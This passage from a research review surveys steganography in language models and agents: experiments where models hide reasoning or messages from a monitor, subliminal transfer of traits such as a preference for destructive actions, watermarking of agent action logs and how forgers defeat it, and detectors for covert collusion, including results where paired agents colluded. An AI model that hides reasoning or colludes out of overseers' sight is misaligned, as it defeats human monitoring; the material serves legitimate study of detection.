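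The researchers rewarded a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for writing hidden values correctly in text that a second model did not judge suspicious. Guessing would get half the values right.

| Ability | Hidden values correct | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Nearly 100% | Very few |
| Messaging | Nearly 100% | About 100 |
| Steganographic reasoning in answers to maths questions | 69% | 760 |
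| Steganographic reasoning in a packing puzzle | 100% | About 20 |

In the packing puzzle, the model tries several ways of packing items of different weights and keeps the best. It doesn't matter much which ways it tries, so it can use these choices to record its hidden calculation. Schulz and colleagues think this makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to compose a sensible answer and do the hidden calculation at once. They point out that agent transcripts are full of similar choices, such as the names of variables in a program. These choices are much like equivalent moves in a board game.

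Models given only instructions and examples, with no extra training, showed the same pattern. Several could hide a message accurately in ordinary text, but none could use working hidden in that text to improve its answers. GPT-5.5 could use hidden working in the packing puzzle, where it got 92 per cent of the hidden problems right, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models tested on the puzzle failed.

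The researchers also trained six models directly on correct examples. The models learned steganographic reasoning in six of 11 combinations of model and task, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as messaging. In the other five, they had not learned it by the end of training, although the researchers stopped fairly early in two of these. The researchers used their strongest training methods only on models below the frontier, so the most capable models might learn more easily.

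### Codes that emerge in training

In the packing puzzle, one large model learned to use hidden working when the researchers rewarded only the final answer, but they had already described the code to it. Researchers often cite *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that training can lead models to produce a code without being asked to. According to Schulz and colleagues, it showed that hidden messaging can emerge when models train against a monitor. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the communicating models' weights stayed fixed and the pressure to collude acted on their instructions, which separate models rewrote after studying the results.

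In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for codes in a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. They did not tell the model to use a code, but rewarded it for correct answers and penalized it whenever its working contained certain words that it would normally need to solve the problem.

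In one task, the model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips without naming its sides. In one of three training runs, it developed a substitute for each banned word. To test whether the model relied on these substitutes, the researchers began its reasoning with one of them, regardless of which side was up. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they supplied the same opening without a substitute, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent, so the model was relying on the substitutes for its answer.

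Another task asked what characters in a story knew or believed, with a penalty for using their names. The model began to replace the names, including names it had not seen during this training. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly constant for both familiar and new names. It had therefore learned to substitute names in general, not just a list of replacements. The main experiments did not test whether the codes still worked after rewording.

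Skaf and colleagues call this steganography because the monitor, which only searched for banned words, could not detect the reasoning. Schulz and colleagues disagree because the reasoning was still legible and was not disguised as text about something else. Anyone reading the model's working on the coin problem could see that it was tracking something with two states. The experiments are good evidence that penalising words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its method, but much weaker evidence that training produces hidden information in text that reads normally. CycleGAN's discriminator similarly failed to detect the faint texture in the maps, but people could not see that texture either.

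### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

A model can also pass on a trait without being rewarded for it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, they told a model (the "teacher") that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered its output to remove any reference to the trait, then trained the original model without the owl instruction (the "student") on the numbers.

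*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student, when asked for its favourite animal, named owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no instruction about owls, served as a control. Cloud and colleagues found that code and written-out mathematical reasoning could also pass on traits, and that a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies could pass these on through numbers. But the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model.

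### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. The student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs that may be unrelated to the trait.

Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's parameters move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two moves together:

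Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If Δ was the step that most directly increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step also increases the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged.

In a made-up example, a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Raising *a* increases the model's preference for owls, and the model outputs the number 0.1*a* + 0.5*b*. Training raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its output rises to 0.1. A student starts from the same original model and takes one training step towards that output, with a learning rate of η = 1. This raises the student's *a* by 0.01 and its *b* by 0.05, so its preference for owls increases slightly, although its training data contained only numbers.

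Now suppose a different model's output is −0.1*a* + 0.5*b*. A step towards the same output of 0.1 would lower its *a* by 0.01, weakening its preference for owls. The same data can therefore have opposite effects on two models, because the connection between owls and numbers depends on how each model is built.

The theorem covers only one small step from a shared starting point. It doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student in the teacher's direction, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on labelled digits, while the student trained only to copy the teacher's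 three extra outputs on images of random noise.

Over 100 runs, the student then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Its training steps had a slight tendency to improve digit recognition. When the researchers removed only the part of each step that did this, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in similar experiments that the effect required a shared starting point.

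Language models are harder to analyse, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference.

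The shift changes what the model says about animals in a way people can understand, but its effect on the numbers is specific to that model. To test this, the researchers applied such shifts to models and measured how well they predicted lists of numbers. The shifts helped models predict lists from the same model, but made the OLMo model worse at predicting lists from Qwen.

### Replications and failures

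The results differ considerably between models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral8B. Teacher and student were the same model in each case. With Qwen, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

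The researchers also replaced the numbers with chess moves, which the teacher wrote as continuations of real openings. The preferences still passed to the student, though generally more weakly. The filter checked only that the notation was valid, and models of this size rarely produced fully legal continuations. The result therefore doesn't show that preferences would pass through games played legally.

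Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest when the additions were of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. With one size of addition, a student of a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of answers when the instructions matched those used in its training, but in 13 per cent when the researchers left them out. The original model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent.

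Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA. The digit recogniser showed it when all parameters were trained, so subliminal learning in general can't be a LoRA artefact, but the language-model version may well be. If so, the effect matters less for companies that retrain whole models.

Other experiments used text with ordinary meaning. Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase sentences, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student model on paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points compared with a control when the sentences were unrelated to animals, and by 18 points when every sentence criticised dolphins. Eagles showed a similar pattern, but the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

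The closest evidence for AI agents comes from Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model to favour destructive actions, such as deleting a file, and had it write plans for tasks that didn't require destructive actions. After removing every plan with a destructive word or tool call, they trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, up from 1.2 per cent before training. A control student, whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions on the same tasks, did so 6.9 per cent of the time.

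The three training runs gave very different results (8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent). The filter also discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans and hardly any of the control's. The student could therefore have learned something about the teacher from which tasks remained, even if every remaining plan was harmless.

Dang and colleagues also tested transfer across model families by training a Qwen student on plans by a Llama teacher. The student's destructive choices rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent on average, but in one of the three runs they fell to 3.6 per cent. The comparison had no Qwen control, and training on plans from a teacher with no destructive bias had also made a Llama student more destructive on this test. The result is therefore weak evidence that the trait itself crossed between families.

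### Transmission without a message

Subliminal learning transmits information in Shannon's sense, because a different teacher would have produced a different student. But nobody has encoded a message, and the owl-loving teacher has no code like Alice's. Its preference affects which numbers it chooses, much as a chess player's habits affect the choice of opening. Training on those numbers changes the student's parameters so that it also prefers owls, without the student decoding any statement about them.

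Subliminal learning also has side effects that a code for one specific preference would not normally have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models' preferences for things related to the teacher's favourite, such as cities in the same region, often grew too. Sometimes a related preference grew more than the one the teacher had.

Van der Weijden and colleagues found that single digits generally transmitted preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers, even though a freely chosen three-digit number can carry about 10 bits and a single digit only about 3.3. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the three-digit lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from those written by a control.

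Someone could still use the effect as a channel by choosing the teacher's trait to influence the student, just as Alice used recognisable agents as symbols in the maze. Nief and colleagues mention this possibility but consider the channel unstable. It would also be slow, because the receiver gets the information only through training.

### What nobody has measured in everyday use

Evidence about deployed models is much scarcer. Dineen and colleagues reported in September 2026 that some frontier agents in simulated tasks began to pass on information they had been instructed to keep confidential. That doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary work. According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They suggest that current training may give models little incentive to hide their reasoning, that models may have too little control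 over their chains of thought, or that the skill may be hard to learn.

A lack of observed cases is less reassuring because researchers don't know what to look for. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual comparison with innocent text is difficult. Collecting samples of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which samples contain no hidden information, and normal reasoning varies from model to model. They cite strange wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which they say could be harmless or an attempt at encoding.

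None of these studies measures how often deployed agents' wording or tool calls depend on information they have no reason to reveal, or how often other agents act on that information. Ordinary transcripts can't show this, because researchers would have to vary the private information while keeping the visible task the same. It is also unclear how often traits pass between models in commercial training. Companies would need to disclose which models supplied the training data, whether the student came from the same starting model as those models, and whether they retrained all of the student's parameters.

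## How much of a mark can an AI agent's action log carry?

A company can hide a mark in its agent's transcripts so that it can later test whether a rival trained a model on them. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives an example for coding agents. The owner adds a particular sentence to the user's request and, after each step that creates a file, inserts a check that the file exists. A model trained on these transcripts learns to make the extra check when it sees the sentence, so the owner can test a suspect model by sending it a request that contains the sentence and looking for the check.

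Good logs are worth protecting because a single high-quality software-repair log reportedly costs about $100 to produce (An, Park and colleagues, *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, 2026). Developers also want to trace a log to its source. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller that passes off a developer's agent as its own. If the agent harms a customer, somebody has to establish which agent acted, but the reseller holds the log.

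These marks are watermarks. Their designers publish how much signal they can fit into a log and how many actions it takes to read that signal.

### One step, taken apart

Each step of an agent's log has up to four places for a signal: the choice of tool, the order of calls that don't depend on each other, the arguments, and the wording. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) mark only the choice of tool or subgoal. In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) leave the tool and its arguments alone and mark the sentence the agent writes beside the call. They train the model to write these sentences in two slightly different styles, and the order of the styles in two consecutive sentences encodes one bit. Their decoder recovered 98.5 per cent of the bits, or 95.2 per cent after tampering.

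Suppose an agent repairs a faulty date parser in seven calls.

| Calls | What the agent can vary | Options | Most bits | Bits, given its habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the failing test | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the function | Search the text or list the folder | 2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Read three files | Their order | 6 | 2.58 | 1 |
| Edit the faulty line | The name of a new variable | 4 | 2 | 1.36 |
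| Run the test again | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.58 | 2.83 |

The last column assumes that the agent searches the text 90 per cent of the time and always starts with the file named in the error message. It also assumes that the agent uses one variable name 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. Of the seven calls, only the search, the second file and the edit then carry any information. The third file carries none because it is whichever one remains. Sending a 128-bit identifier without changing these habits would take at least 46 such logs.

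The agent's wording can carry more bits. If the agent writes a sentence before each call, and each sentence has one place where two words would do equally well, the seven sentences add 7 bits. But the observer may never see these sentences. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8 per cent showed only the agent's actions and hid its reasoning.

### Capacity in real logs

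AgentMark measures how much of a mark the action logs of working agents can carry. The model gives a probability for each available action, and the software around it picks one. In the paper's example, a ticket-booking agent assigns 40 per cent to searching, 25 to booking, 15 to paying, 12 to checking in and 8 to changing the booking.

The software turns this list into a draw between groups of equally likely actions. The group contains only searching 15 per cent of the time, the top two actions 20 per cent, the top three 9 per cent, the top four 16 per cent and all five 40 per cent. The software uses a shared key to draw the group and the message to pick an action from it. Searching still comes up 40 per cent of the time, because it belongs to every group. The step carries nearly 1.6 bits on average. The list has an entropy of 2.1 bits, but most of the difference is used to draw the group.

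Researchers have measured how much of a mark an agent's action log can carry on two common benchmarks. In ToolBench, agents call web services to answer requests, and in ALFWorld they do household chores in a text game. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate estimate from five smaller models.

| Measurement | ToolBench | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| AgentMark, bits per step | 0.49 | 1.19 to 1.34 |
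| AgentMark, bits per task | 4.9 | 25.5 to 28.4 |
| AgentMark as retested by Gao and colleagues, bits per task | 1.7 | 49 to 54 |
| Ji and colleagues, bits per step | 1.01 to 1.51 | – |

The estimates differ by a factor of two or three, partly because the researchers used different models. They also depend on how the researchers ask for the probabilities. Ji and colleagues compared two ways of asking and found that the resulting entropies were only weakly correlated from step to step (0.13).

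This also weakens AgentMark's guarantee, because the method preserves the probabilities the model writes out, which may differ from those it would otherwise have followed. The practical effect seems small, though. Success rates fell from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent on familiar ALFWorld tasks and from 59.9 to 59.7 per cent on ToolBench.

### Favouring some actions

Many marks carry no identifier and only show whether a log came from the owner's agent. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a mark of this kind on simulated social media users, who could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download posts. In each round, the software uses a secret key and the round number to pick three of the six actions, then raises their probabilities. To read the mark, the owner works out the three favoured actions for every round and counts how often the agent took one of them.

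An unmarked agent should choose a favoured action in about 25 of 50 rounds. The owner converts the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above chance, and treats any score over 2 as evidence of the mark. Twelve marked runs scored between 3.96 and 4.81, or 39 to 42 favoured actions. Twelve unmarked runs scored at most 1.41. In theory about 2 per cent of unmarked runs would score over 2, but 12 runs without a false alarm can't rule out a rate as high as 22 per cent.

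The bias must have been strong, because the minimum setting, which raises the favoured probabilities by half, should produce only about 30 to 35 favoured actions. The simulated users had no task to complete, so nobody could measure the effect on success. But when AgentMark applied a similar bias to familiar ALFWorld tasks, success fell from 89.5 to 78.8 per cent.

Rewording a comment doesn't damage Agent Guide's mark, which lies in the decision to comment. A missing record does much more damage, because every later action moves up one place and the detector compares it with the actions favoured in the wrong round. Reordering the log causes the same mismatch for each action that moves. An and colleagues found that detection collapsed after they deleted a small share of the actions. In their tests, Agent Guide also failed to give a clear result on complete logs, though they used different models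 and tasks from the original tests.

An and colleagues use the agent's previous three actions, rather than the round's number, to determine which actions to favour. Those three actions produce eight keyed lists, and an action's probability rises with the number of lists it appears on. For every run of four consecutive actions, the detector checks the fourth against the lists that the first three produce. Deleting an action spoils at most four of these runs, and the detector can still read the rest. Shuffling the whole log would spoil nearly all of them.

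To control false positives, the owner scores the same log with 1,000 random keys. If the log is unrelated to the owner's key, that key is no more likely than the others to score near the top, so the owner can hold the false-positive rate to 1 per cent for a log of any length. The mark passed this test in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, with z-scores from 2.53 to 11.44. These scores pool many tasks, such as 200 requests on ToolBench, so they don't show how often a single log would be enough to detect the mark.

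An and colleagues say that the mark preserves the agent's usefulness, but their main experiments measure detection, not task success. One setting gives reason to doubt the claim, because the software raises any probability below 20 per cent to 20 per cent before adding the bias. If an agent would normally take one action 90 per cent of the time and three others 5, 3 and 2 per cent, this step alone cuts the first action's probability to 60 per cent.

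Ji and colleagues retested this type of mark on sets of 20 ToolBench logs, using one previous action instead of three. They detected the mark in every complete set, and in 81 to 93 per cent of sets after deleting 30 per cent of the actions. When they reworded the tools' names and descriptions, detection fell to between 5 and 17 per cent, because the detector could no longer match the actions. Their own version groups tools by meaning, which helps the mark survive renaming but roughly halves its capacity.

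They also showed that someone without the key can forge such a mark, which makes it weaker proof of origin. A forger can collect marked logs, note which action tends to follow which, and chain these pairs into a new log. Between 76 and 98 per cent of these forgeries passed as the owner's work, depending on the model.

### Two marks in one log

Gao and colleagues put two marks in each log because the reseller they consider can both delete and rewrite records. The first mark is in the choice of action, as in the other systems, but it leaves the stated probabilities unchanged. The software uses a key and the previous step's records to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each available action. It then raises *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the action's probability, and takes the action with the highest result.

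Suppose the date-parser agent searches the text with probability 0.9 and lists the folder with probability 0.1. The key gives each action a number, which is raised to the power of 1 divided by the action's probability, and the agent takes the action with the higher result. If the numbers are 0.40 for searching and 0.85 for listing, the results are 0.36 and 0.20, so the agent searches. If the number for listing is 0.95 instead, its result is 0.60 and the agent lists the folder. Over many keys, the frequency of each action matches its probability.

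The mark is that the chosen actions tend to have high numbers. The detector recalculates *r* for each action taken and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which averages 1 per decision in an unmarked log. Gao and colleagues proved that the average in a marked log is at least 1 plus half the decision's entropy, measured with natural logarithms. Their exact formula gives 1.5 for an even choice between two actions, about 1.26 for a 90–10 choice and 1 for a forced move. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a typical marked log would therefore need about 27 even choices, or about 95 choices at 90–10, to be detected.

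The second mark is the number of records after each decision. A key and the decision's position determine whether one or two records should follow, and the software adds a redundant record where there should be two. An ordinary log, with one record per decision, matches this pattern at any given decision about half the time, so the chance that it matches at 30 decisions in a row is about one in a billion.

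At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a single ALFWorld log revealed the first mark in 87 to 94 per cent of cases and the second in 85 to 86 per cent. ToolBench logs have only about 1.4 usable decisions each, and detection of the second mark reached 100 per cent only when ten logs were combined. The researchers also measured task success with TRACE and with a mark that favours some actions.

| Tasks | Unmarked | Favoured actions | TRACE |
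|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 82.4 | 74.3 | 83.6 |
| ALFWorld, new surroundings | 81.3 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| ToolBench | 77.2 | 77.6 | 76.6 |

The differences between TRACE and the unmarked agent are no larger than the variation between runs. Favouring certain actions hurt performance most on the long household tasks, where a step often has only one sensible action.

The first mark was still detectable after the researchers deleted 70 per cent of the records, while the second failed at about 50 per cent. This test was milder than An and colleagues' because it removed only the results of actions. It kept the actions in order, so the effect of reordering is unknown.

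For the rewriting test, a language model replaced recorded actions with other plausible ones, which falsifies the log rather than just rewording it. The first mark disappeared once about half of the actions had been replaced, and its score then dropped below chance because every substitute was an action not chosen in the draw. The second mark didn't change. Defeating both generally required deleting 70 per cent of the records and replacing at least 60 per cent of the actions.

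### Reading a robot from video

An observer can sometimes detect a mark without a log. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) detected marks in simulated and real robots from motion capture and from video. An accident investigator could use such a mark to identify the control software a machine was running without trusting its own records.

Many robot policies calculate an intended action, such as the force a motor should apply, and add random noise to it. Amir and colleagues generate this noise from a secret seed and filter it so that most of its energy lies in a secret band of frequencies. To check for the mark, the owner regenerates the noise, stretches it to fit the camera's timing and compares it with the robot's movement using coherency, which works like a correlation at each frequency.

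A policy that adds no noise can't carry the mark. When a policy does carry it, the robot's weight and friction may weaken or delay the signal, but they don't lower its coherency as long as the robot responds in a constant, linear way. Coherency falls when other movement interferes with the mark. If the interference is as strong as the mark at some frequency, the squared coherency there is 0.5, and if it is nine times as strong, the squared coherency is 0.1.

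Amir and colleagues proved that each action on its own keeps its usual distribution. But the mark makes successive actions dependent, because filtering makes each noise value resemble the ones before it. Willy could look for that pattern without knowing the seed, so the mark falls short of Cachin's perfect security, which requires the whole trajectory to keep its usual distribution.

### Could two agents use the same room?

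Two agents that already shared a key and a code could send messages through the same free choices AgentMark uses. At 4.9 bits per ToolBench task, they could send one of about 30 prearranged messages in each task. A household task could carry five or six letters.

An owner has advantages that the agents may lack. In Agent Guide, AgentMark, TRACE and An and colleagues' system, software outside the model picks the action, using exact arithmetic and a secret key. Agents from different developers would have to do this themselves, and may have no key in common. Chen and Gündüz point out that, without shared random numbers, the receiver can learn nothing about the message from an action whose probabilities are the same for every message. The receiver may also need to know which actions were available to the sender and how probable each was. An owner can record these details, but a stranger would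 have to guess them.

Watermarking is easier than secret communication in other ways too. TRACE adds 11 or 12 redundant records to an average ALFWorld log, and anyone reading the log could notice them. That does the owner little harm as long as the reseller can't remove the mark, but it could expose two agents trying to communicate in secret. The owner can also repeat the same mark in every log and combine the evidence, whereas an agent may have only one log in which to send its partner a message.

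## How can an observer tell that actions carry a hidden signal?

Unlike the owner of a watermark, Willy has no key and doesn't know what to look for, so he needs other evidence. He can compare an agent's behaviour with a model of how it normally behaves, or look for signs that a partner learns more from that behaviour than an outsider could.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 agent runs carry a hidden signal. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other runs. It flags 90 runs with a signal and 999 without one, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. If signals were ten times rarer, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

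Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would make nearly half of the alarms correct. A second detector could help even more. If it had the first detector's original error rates and checked only the flagged runs, it would keep 81 runs with a signal and about ten without. But this assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, and an innocent agent with an odd habit may well set off both.

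Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with a signal scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A detector with a high AUROC may still miss most signals when false alarms have to be rare.

### Comparing games with human play

Ritchey and Rego used their collection of human tic-tac-toe moves as a model of normal behaviour and tested three detectors on programs that hid messages in their games:

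- The rule-based detector counts how often a player breaks certain rules and flags the player if the count is too high.
- The feature-based detector measures several features of the play and learns from examples where to draw the line between human and suspicious play.
- The probabilistic detector learns how likely people and programs are to make each move in each position, and flags games that are not likely enough to be human.

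The feature-based detector did best when Willy couldn't predict a program's style of play, with an accuracy above 97 per cent against every program tested. When he could predict it, the rule-based detector was more accurate and needed fewer games. The probabilistic detector was the least accurate overall.

People sometimes made plainly stupid moves, so perfect play stands out whether or not it hides a message. This weakens the results, because the detectors learned to tell human play from program play. They would probably also flag a program that played perfectly without hiding a message.

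When Willy watches an AI agent, he already knows it is a program, so he needs to know how that program behaves when it has no message to send. Even that may not be enough. Chang and Echizen's maze detector had examples of ordinary routes and still did little better than guessing on new routes.

### Watching another company's agents

Willy has even less information when the agents belong to other companies. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* considers rival suppliers whose agents bid for contracts on a shared platform. A few agents could secretly agree on who wins each round by exchanging only a few bits. The platform's operator can see some or all of the messages, tool calls and timing, but not the agents' private prompts or internal workings.

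The proposed detector combines five measurements:

- how well an agent's output predicts the outcome, such as who wins, over repeated runs
- whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than it would be if their identities were shuffled
- how far the agents' wording departs from its usual frequencies
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and arguments of tool calls

A classifier turns these into one score. The operator then sets the alarm threshold so that at most 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, of runs known to be innocent would trigger it. Nobody knows how well this works, because the paper's results tables contain placeholders for experiments that have not yet been run.

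The paper does give a theoretical limit, which, like Cachin's, depends on the relative entropy ε. With natural logarithms and a false-positive rate of α, the detector catches at most

α + √(ε/2)

of the signals. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate and an ε of 0.005 for everything the operator sees, the limit is 6 per cent. If the operator sees only half of the colluders' messages, it falls to about 4.5 per cent.

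By the paper's reasoning, signals below a certain rate escape every test of this kind. The paper also states that giving agents tools lowers this threshold and so makes detection harder. This seems backwards, since a lower threshold would leave fewer signals undetectable. Tools give agents more room for variation, which should raise the threshold.

### Is the message more useful to Bob?

If a signal leaves the sender's behaviour statistically unchanged, ε is zero and watching the sender alone can't reveal it. But the sender sends a message because the receiver can use it. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare how much the same message helps two readers. The receiver knows the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor gives both readers a task and scores each with and without the message.

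Let *U* be the best score that a reader can achieve. The message's value to that reader is

*I* = *U*(with message) − *U*(without message).

The steganographic gap is the difference between its value to the receiver and its value to the sentinel:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel).

Dividing this by *I*(receiver) gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's value that only the receiver can use.

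Suppose one agent writes a report on a software bug and its partner tries to fix the bug. The partner succeeds 30 per cent of the time without the report and 80 per cent with it, a gain of 50 percentage points. An equally capable stranger goes from 30 to 40 per cent, a gain of 10 points. The gap between the two gains is 40 points, and dividing it by the partner's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.8. The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, so a single hidden bit could produce a gap this large if it identified what to fix, while a long hidden message about something else would produce none.

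Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models reading their own reasoning, with codes that the researchers had mostly chosen. In one experiment, the receiver saw its reasoning in plain text while an equally capable sentinel saw some of the words in a simple cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the share of enciphered words increased.

In another experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West".

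| Code words the receiver uses | Code words the sentinel knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |

The sentinel lacked two code words in each of the last two rows, but it did much better when it had the other two, perhaps because they helped it infer the rest. Having the sentinel reason for longer also narrowed the gap because it more often worked out what the words meant.

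A further test used a code that anyone could read. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality, and the model's summaries became negative about English applicants and positive about Welsh ones. But the original model could predict the decisions from these summaries with the same accuracy, 88 per cent, so there was no positive gap.

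The result depends heavily on the task. The cipher changed letters but not digits, so it barely affected the sentinel's answers to maths problems. The gap grew sharply when the task was to spot remarks about being tested that the researchers had inserted into the same reasoning. An auditor who used only the maths problems would have missed the hidden remarks.

A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver may fail to use even an open message. An auditor can check for this by trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a hidden signal. The auditor must also be able to replay the message to both the receiver and the sentinel without real-world consequences, and the signal has to affect the task while the auditor is still watching.

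### Rewording a message and watching the partner

A partner may be able to read a code without acting on it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether the partner's decisions depend on a message's exact wording. Willy takes the partner's logged prompt, rewords the sender's message without changing its meaning, and replays both versions. He then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model with the partner's role and the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

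The test took place in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. One seller sent scripted messages whose first letter could signal a second seller to hold its price (S) or lower it (L). Suppose the second seller lowers its price in all five replays of the original message, but in only two of five when the message is reworded. The total variation distance between the two sets of replies is 0.6. Replies also vary by chance, so Denamganaï subtracted the distance expected between two sets of replies to the same message. The final score is the second seller's result minus an outsider's.

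For comparison, another language model read every seller's messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

| Market | Partner minus outsider | Markets the message reader flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 10 |
| Secret code | 0.59 | 6 |
| Secret code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 | 9 |
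| Secret code, with a stated intention that disagrees | 0.53 | 9 |

All the scores with a code were clearly above zero, unlike those without one. The message reader did badly because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices even when nobody was colluding. When it read only the scripted seller's messages, it found no collusion in any market.

In this experiment, Willy could also have found the code by counting how often the partner lowered its price after each first letter. In the markets where the sender also stated an intention, the partner did so about 52 percentage points more often after an L than after an S. But Willy would have had to think of checking first letters, whereas the replay test doesn't require guessing where the code is.

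Replaying can also reveal a signal that counting cannot. Because Alice used random keys on the little board, Willy could watch thousands of games without finding any link between her moves and what Bob did next. But if he could replay one game to Bob with the same key and a different move, Bob would read a different message and might act differently.

The test can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording, because rewording preserves the meaning. It also missed the sellers who colluded through a shared bonus without using a code. All the positive results come from one model following a simple code it was given, so they don't show how well the test would work on a code that agents developed themselves.

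### Who benefits from the actions?

Willy might instead look at the outcome and check whether some agents do suspiciously well at the others' expense. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own action. If two suspected colluders have an average regret of 1 and the other agents have an average of 4, the pair has an advantage of 3.

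The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those from a public channel alone. They also had a language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. They tested 19 models, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to maximise the pair's combined reward.

| Instructions | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
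|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

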